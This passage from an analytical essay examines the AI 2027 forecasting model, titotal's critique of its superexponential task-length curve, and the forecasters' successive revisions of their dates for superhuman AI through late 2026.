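As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The starting level doesn't appear in the formula, so AI that could barely do anything in 2025 would still reach tasks of infinite length before the end of 2029.

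The effect is easiest to see by comparing the curve with an ordinary exponential. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's ten-year tasks, without any help from AI in doing the research:

| Task length at the start | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 16 | about 6 years | about 37 months |
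| 15 nanoseconds | about 52 | about 20 years | about 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the exponential by more than 13 years and the other curve by eight months. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the project's actual simulation. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035, probably because many simulated futures used the slower curves, for which the starting level matters.

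titotal acknowledges that a curve that eventually goes to infinity can still be a good approximation over a short period. But there should be some reason to choose it over other curves, and titotal found the reasons weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That may not be true of AI trained on huge numbers of examples, because far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies held older models longer before release, recent progress has been slower than the release dates suggest, which counts against the curve.

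The version of the model that Lifland and Jurkovic preferred had a different problem. Its write-up fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, assuming that AI scores would level off a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve leveled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland replied that this made no sense either, because solutions scoring twice as high already existed. Both points are fair, and they show the difficulty Modis had in finding a ceiling from early data. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve, however. The forecasters entered their own dates, which Lifland said the curve had informed.

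### Six curves through the same data

To show how little the METR data settled, titotal drew six curves that could each be said to fit them, provided that one accepts a plausible-sounding reason for ignoring some of the points. In June 2025, they gave these dates for a superhuman coder:

| Assumption about progress | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
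| The AI 2027 superexponential, with Jurkovic's estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the fast pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| An S-curve that levels off at ten-hour tasks | never | never |

None of these is titotal's own forecast. They show that a forecaster's choice of curve can matter more than the data. The ten-hour ceiling in the last row was arbitrary and could just as well have been a hundred hours. When titotal fitted a superexponential curve to the METR points, it matched them about as well as the curve that speeds up gradually, and both curves had three adjustable numbers. By 2030, the superexponential curve had gone to infinity, while the gradual one had reached tasks that take a few months.

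More data have since made some of the six look worse. The first row is already wrong according to the AI Futures Project, whose members still don't think a superhuman AI researcher exists. The last row also looks doubtful. An indirect estimate of the task length for September 2026, based on an index of AI capabilities, is 26.7 hours with 80 percent success, but some critics think such figures are far too high for real work.

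### Sorting the objections

Most of titotal's objections are undercutting, so they leave open whether the model's dates are right. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the critique, took its message to be that the work behind AI 2027 should not persuade anyone who didn't already find the scenario credible. A reader who expected a superhuman coder by 2027 only because of the simulations should return to their earlier estimate, which might have been 2029 or 2060.

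The superexponential curve has very little to do with an intelligence explosion, although its rise to infinity looks like one. It rises steeply because the model assumes that each doubling of task length is easier than the last, whether humans or AIs do the research. The speedup from AI helping with AI research is a separate part of the model and also applies to the exponential curve. Someone could therefore reject the superexponential curve and still accept Good's feedback loop.

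One objection does concern the feedback, which the model represents with a formula for how much faster research becomes as AI improves. When titotal ran the formula backward, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. This gap is good evidence that the formula was wrong for those years, and a forecast that relied on it would probably predict the superhuman coder too early. It is weak evidence about what would happen once AI did all the research, because that depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

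Near the end, titotal is confident about "a software-only singularity not working", meaning that AI couldn't set off an explosion by improving its own software without more computers. If true, this would rule out one important kind of intelligence explosion, whatever its date. But the critique gives no argument for it. The flaws in the timeline model don't support the claim, because that model only goes as far as the superhuman coder, and the explosion comes afterwards. titotal would need other evidence, such as a value of r well below 1 or signs that a shortage of computers for experiments would stall the research.

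The critique advises making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, since even AI 2027's wide ranges understate how little anyone knows. That advice is hard to take as reassurance, because widening the ranges may add probability to early dates as well as late ones.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo on the day the critique appeared, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He withdrew the argument about release delays and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. He also admitted that a graph the group had shared on social media didn't represent a typical run of its simulation. Alexander and Kokotajlo had used versions of that graph to compare new AI models with the forecast, so people may have given the apparent match too much weight.

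Lifland conceded nothing on the main question. He defended using judgment where data were missing, called the model the "least bad" one available and invited critics to build a better one. Being the best available is a reason to consult a model, but it doesn't make the model accurate. Another commenter, Ben West, asked which model people should use instead, and titotal's critique doesn't offer one.

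In his reply, Lifland said his updated models gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. For someone sure that task length wouldn't grow superexponentially by itself, he said, the chance would be significantly lower but still above 10 percent. The disputed curve therefore mattered a great deal for 2027 but much less for whether anyone would build such an AI by 2050, since even titotal's long-run exponential gets there by 2035.

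Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the group's median, but later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. In July 2025, his median for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

### A delay in the newspapers

In December 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. A month later, the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as their new horizon for superintelligence. Other newspapers ran similar stories.

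As the AI Futures Project pointed out, such stories compared two different things. The old date was the most likely year, while the new one was what the model produced with median settings. Some of the articles also presented the date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's settings. The medians for AI at the level of top experts show a smaller change:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
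|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by less than three years and Lifland's by about four. These delays matter to anyone planning for 2028, but they were small compared with earlier changes in the other direction. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's was around 2050 in early 2020.

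The revision also barely changed the chance of superhuman AI by 2100, because a four-year delay moves very little of these forecasters' probability past that date. The same delay can matter a lot for an earlier deadline. Kokotajlo first gave AI at the level of top experts an even chance of arriving by some point in 2028, then moved that date to the end of 2030, so he must have become less confident that it would arrive by 2028.

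The forecasters had changed their minds about when superintelligence would arrive, but they still believed that people would build it. A reader who saw only the word "delays" might have concluded that they were starting to doubt this.

### Earlier dates and a slower takeoff

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The main reason for the change was that AI had been completing longer tasks sooner than the group expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed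 him, and he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's check of the scenario against events, found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, the estimate of the pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. A scenario can therefore be wrong about its dates and still be useful for describing the order of events.

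In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on task length than they had before. They accepted two of titotal's complaints, that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder and that disagreements about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the excess of this speedup over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, giving a date around May 2028.

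This method avoids the infinite curve, but its inputs come partly from surveys in which employees estimate their own speed. People can misjudge that badly, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought it was longer.

The August update made two other changes that affect how to read the forecasts. First, Lifland and colleagues now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately holding it back. Their earlier papers were unclear about this. The forecasts are therefore conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and an overall probability has to account for the chance of one. Suppose a forecast gives superhuman AI a 60 percent chance by some year, and a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a deliberate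 slowdown that would cut this to 20 percent. The reader's overall chance should be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent.

Second, they added the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect, much like the generation time in Ord's analysis. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. The same update moved the forecast dates for AI at the level of top experts slightly earlier, so the forecasters came to expect such AI sooner but thought a sudden explosion afterwards was less likely.

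### The revision of November 2026

The latest change was much larger. After METR reported on AI research at Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown.

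Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their own model had put the chance of so large a speedup by that month below 4 percent. This supports titotal's general warning that such models understate their uncertainty. It also shows why a flawed forecasting model is no reason to expect later dates, since this one appears to have been too slow.

Others drew more limited conclusions from the METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and advised people to prepare for both early and later dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw strong evidence that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. AI was producing more research labor than he had expected, but he thought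 the result "could still go either way" because more labor might not be enough without more computers for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) went further in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that people who expect a long wait usually think the difficult step comes after AI can do AI research, when it has to master fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. A report about AI research at one company provides no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, which would weaken the case for the early date. The first objection would apply equally if AI became superhuman at AI research in 2040.

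Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that smarter minds would be hard to design. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he instead disputes the curves, comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimate of 26.7 hours for September is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Unlike most of titotal's objections, this is direct evidence that AI is less capable than the forecasts assume. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, though, and may be well ahead of the other two.

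If AI does worse at real work than on benchmarks because real work is messier, and that gap keeps growing, Naam's evidence counts against rapid change (R) as well as the early dates. It would also count against an intelligence explosion, because AI research is messy too. If the gap closes within a few years, the forecasters will have been wrong mainly about timing.

The end of 2027 will test the new forecast, but it won't settle the wider claims. Someone might have given AI at the level of top experts a 50 percent chance of arriving by then and a 90 percent chance by 2100. If it hasn't arrived when 2028 begins, they should still give it an 80 percent chance by 2100. We would learn more about an intelligence explosion if AI took over all AI research in 2027, as the forecasters expect, and then improved no faster than before. The forecasters would have been right about the date, but the feedback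 loop would have failed to speed up progress in its first real test.
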